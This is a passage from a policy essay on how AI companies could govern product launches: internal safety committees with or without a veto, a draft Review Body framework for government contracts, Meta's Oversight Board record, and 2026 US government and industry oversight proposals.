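A committee may not judge launches better than executives do. Members who gain nothing from a launch may also lose nothing by delaying it. If a product does harm, people will ask why the committee approved it, but if a useful product arrives three months late, hardly anyone will blame the committee. Members may therefore be biased toward blocking launches, as executives are toward approving them. The committee's bias is better when the harm would be permanent, because a wrong approval then does far more damage than a wrong delay, but it may well be worse when the company can fix a problem within a day.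 The argument that a committee would judge better therefore supports a veto over launches that could do irreversible harm, but is much less convincing for other launches.

### Objections to a veto

A veto might let the chief executive avoid responsibility after a disaster by pointing out that the committee had approved the launch. The rule for research on human subjects avoids this, because approval never obliges anyone to go ahead. Under that rule, a chief executive would still have to decide to launch and sign for the decision.

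The committee can keep a product off the market but can't choose what the company builds instead, so it has less power than the chief executive, who is also unelected. This weakens the objection that a handful of unelected committee members would control products that hundreds of millions of people use. The objection is much stronger against a veto that no one can override, which is a good reason to let the board overrule the committee.

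A more serious worry is that a company may respond to a veto by weakening the committee that holds it. Executives can tolerate an outspoken adviser, but they may want a committee with a veto to be agreeable and badly informed. Rules on members' independence help, though no rule can make executives volunteer a problem that the committee doesn't know to ask about. But executives who fear an embarrassing public report also have reason to prefer a docile committee. And if a launch has to wait for approval, executives who stall the committee only delay the launch.

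Delaying a launch also hurts people. If a medical model would catch ten more cancers early each week, a six-week hold would delay 60 diagnoses, and those patients will probably never know why. The committee should have to estimate this harm in its written decision. Publicly known delays have so far lasted only a few weeks to a month or two.

Finally, if one company holds back, its rivals may take the lead. That concern was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its commitment to pause. Holding back a launch sets a company back less than pausing training, because it can keep improving the model in the meantime. But during a long hold, the company could still lose its lead and the revenue that pays for its chips. The board is better placed to weigh the danger of launching against the danger of falling behind than a safety committee or the executives competing with those rivals.

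### A committee that cannot block

In 2026 a former Google DeepMind employee published a detailed alternative, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. It is a draft policy for a company that sells AI to armed forces, police and intelligence agencies. It would bar the company's AI from selecting and attacking targets without appropriate human control over each attack, and from turning bulk data into profiles of people who aren't already under individual investigation. A Review Body of seven senior staff would check contracts against these limits, but it couldn't block a contract.

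For a contract that might break a limit, the procedure works like this:

1. The Review Body has ten business days to examine the contract, and can take ten more. If it hasn't objected by then, the contract may go ahead.
2. If it finds a violation, it tells the chief scientist within two business days. The chief scientist then has two more to proceed anyway or send the matter to the chief executive.
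3. The contract waits until one of them starts fixing the problem or explains in writing why the company will proceed. (Another passage allows 30 days for the explanation, so a company adopting the policy would need to settle which rule applies.)
4. A yearly report tells all AI staff how many findings the leaders overrode, who overrode them, and whether the Review Body still disagreed.
5. If six of the seven members still object, or five in a case about the use of force, the matter goes to a committee of the board. The directors don't have to act.

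The author expected to bargain and included the route to the board partly as something to give away.

Executives may abolish the Review Body, but they must give AI staff 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings. Cutting its budget requires the same notice. The author thought Google had quietly weakened its 2018 AI principles, and wanted these rules to prevent a repeat.

The policy relies on pressure from employees. Those assigned to a project can ask whether it complies with the limits. If leaders have overridden a finding against the project, the company cannot require them to keep working on it. At a company that competes hard for researchers, their refusal could do more damage than bad press.

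But the design gives up much of the publicity it depends on. Employees see the number of overrides but not the findings, so they can't tell whether an override concerned a minor contract term or a weapons system. The public sees neither. The report might appear eleven months after the contract began. The author hopes to keep the findings under attorney-client privilege by having a company lawyer attend the discussions, though that may not work for findings about safety. A launch committee would need a faster version, in which the company publishes the objection and the executives' answer before the launch.

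Even this policy includes one veto. Nobody may remove or change the systems that monitor how customers use the AI without the Review Body's approval, because all the other checks depend on those systems.

### One launch dispute under both designs

Suppose a company plans to launch Pipette, an AI laboratory assistant, on June 1. Testers get past its safeguards against biological weapons in 6% of attempts, and the company's limit is 1%. Fixing this would take six weeks. The company expects to earn $40 million a week from Pipette, so the wait would cost it $240 million. The committee votes 5 to 2 against the launch.

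| Person | If the committee can only object in public | If the committee can block unless the board overrules it |
|---|---|---|
| Product manager | Prepares an answer for the press | Has a reason to fix the safeguards early, and also a reason to hide the 6% |
| Committee member | Objects freely, since others will decide | May hesitate to cost the company $240 million |
| Chief executive | Launches if the bad publicity would cost less than $240 million | Has to wait or persuade the directors |
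| Director | Can stay out of it | Has to vote if the chief executive appeals |
| Attacker | May learn that a product on sale has weak safeguards | Can't use the product yet |

If the committee can only object in public, and the chief executive expects the objection to cost $100 million in lost customers and staff, Pipette launches on time. Publicity is therefore least effective against the most profitable launches. However, committee members can be more candid under this design because an objection doesn't stop the product.

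The bigger problem is that a public objection could help attackers. To alarm the public, the committee has to explain that Pipette's safeguards against biological weapons often fail, which an attacker would also like to know. If it says only that it has "concerns", few people will care. Adult mode was different because parents could easily understand the objection, and publishing it would have helped nobody do harm.

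A company could use both designs. The committee could block launches that might do irreversible harm, such as Pipette or any model that customers can download. For other launches, it would publish its objection, and the executives would have to answer it before going ahead.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has both binding and advisory power. Its rulings on whether a post stays up are binding. It also recommends policy changes, which Meta can refuse but must respond to publicly within 60 days.

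The Oversight Board issued 65 decisions in 2024. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) puts the total at more than 200. According to the Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, Meta has kept its promise to honor these rulings.

Meta's record on the Oversight Board's recommendations depends on what counts as compliance. Yoshino and Lemos, both Board members, write that Meta has adopted roughly 75% in whole or in part. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* gives 80% of 326 recommendations, but this includes those Meta has only agreed to explore. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) has a more useful breakdown, as of August 2025.

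| What happened to the recommendation | Number |
|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta fully implemented it | 60 |
| Published information shows that Meta partly implemented it | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done this or already does it, but has published no proof | 47 |
| Meta declined, omitted or reframed it | 72 |

Published information shows that Meta at least partly implemented 107 of these 315 recommendations (34%). The figure of about 75% also includes work in progress and work for which Meta has published no proof.

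Meta clearly has a better record of following binding rulings than recommendations, but the rulings also require less. Taking down one post is easy, while a recommendation may involve rebuilding a system that billions of people use. A case about Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, offers a closer comparison. In June 2023 the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove a video in which he threatened his opponents, and also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend him, arguing that a suspension would be inconsistent with its policies (Reuters' *Meta rejects recommendation to suspend former Cambodia PM from Facebook* (2023)). Suspending a head of government was still the harder request, so the case doesn't show whether Meta would have obeyed a binding order to do it.

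Meta has also kept some of its biggest decisions away from the Board. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the company asked for the Board's guidance, then withdrew the request. Platformer's *How Facebook undercut the Oversight Board* recalls critics' fear that Facebook would make all the relevant decisions itself once the stakes were high enough. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking program and loosened its rules on topics such as immigration and gender identity. The Board criticized these changes three months later and made 17 recommendations, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). One recommendation was to remove "transgenderism" from the hateful conduct policy. A year after Meta responded, its *Oversight Board recommendations* still listed this one as "Assessing Feasibility".

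The Board can only advise on changes to the rules for everyone, which are much closer to a product launch than a ruling on one post is. Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, credits the Board with meaningful independence and real reforms. But Douek writes in *The Meta Oversight Board’s First Term* that it has power over Meta "only insofar and for as long as Meta permits it to". Meta has so far chosen to continue the arrangement, and in May 2026 it extended the Board's funding through 2028 (Rooprai, 2026, *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028*).

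Yoshino and Lemos advise AI companies to set up independent bodies that rule on specific cases and publish their reasons. They want these bodies to have funding the company can't take back and members it can remove only for cause. They would keep binding decisions separate from advice and require the company to respond publicly to both. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of the Board adds that a body that acts only after harm occurs is too slow for AI. That is a fair criticism of copying the Board directly, since the Board usually rules on posts that people have already seen.

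These members have an interest in recommending their own model of oversight. The Board is trying to extend its influence beyond Meta, as Bell (2026) reports in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. But their advice is sensible, and the Board's record shows that a large technology company will obey an outside body on narrow questions for years, though not what the company would do if that body delayed its most important product.

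### Would a government or joint body be enough?

If a company can weaken any committee it creates, perhaps someone outside the company should have the power to stop a launch. Several proposals from 2026 would give that power to the US government.

The Senate draft that Stan describes would also impose a duty of care on AI companies. A bipartisan House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft that would let a judge halt a model only if it posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage (The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026)). None of these three proposals is law.

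An emergency power like those in the House bill and Anthropic's draft wouldn't replace a review committee. Adult mode would fall far below the limits in Anthropic's draft. Even for a model that might exceed them, a judge would need evidence that the threat was imminent, and before a launch most of that evidence is inside the company. A committee's written objection could be the best evidence available. An agency that had to approve every frontier model could take over more of the committee's work, but drug companies still need internal quality units when the Food and Drug Administration approves their drugs.

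The current US review system is voluntary. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a 30-day window in which companies can give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of hacking. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finished a testing framework in August but had not published it by September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

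The government's testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is also less independent than its formal status suggests. It is officially an independent division of the Commerce Department, but in November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had begun answering informally to a White House office. A company that wanted to launch over its committee's objection might be able to lobby that office instead of responding to the committee.

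The government can sometimes restrict a model without a law written for the purpose. On June 12, days after the executive order, it took export control action over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's latest models, according to BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026). Politico reported three days later that the government might modify the action. Companies have difficulty planning for this kind of intervention because no published standard defines in advance what would make a model acceptable. BBB National Programs argues that voluntary review helps the government and companies exchange information, but that accountability usually also needs standards and independent evaluation.

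Outside audits would supply some of that. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. It would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release in June, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Companies launch models far more often than twice a year, so auditors would examine many launches only afterward. They could still discover that executives had bypassed the committee or given it misleading figures. Audits therefore depend on an internal committee, or at least an internal procedure, that auditors can check.

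An agreement among companies would address the worry about rivals most directly. In September 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were discussing a joint safety body that could set common standards, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. The body might also set checkpoints that developers would have to meet as their models become more powerful. If every company had to meet the same checkpoint, a committee that held back a launch would give away much less of its company's lead. Companies outside the agreement could still take advantage of a delay, and competitors who agree to delay products may need the government's help to avoid breaking antitrust law.

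A joint body could set the limits instead of the committee. It could less easily replace the committee's knowledge of a particular model, unless its own testers worked inside every company. Each company would still need someone with the authority to hold back a model that failed a checkpoint, and its rivals would want proof that this person had used that authority.
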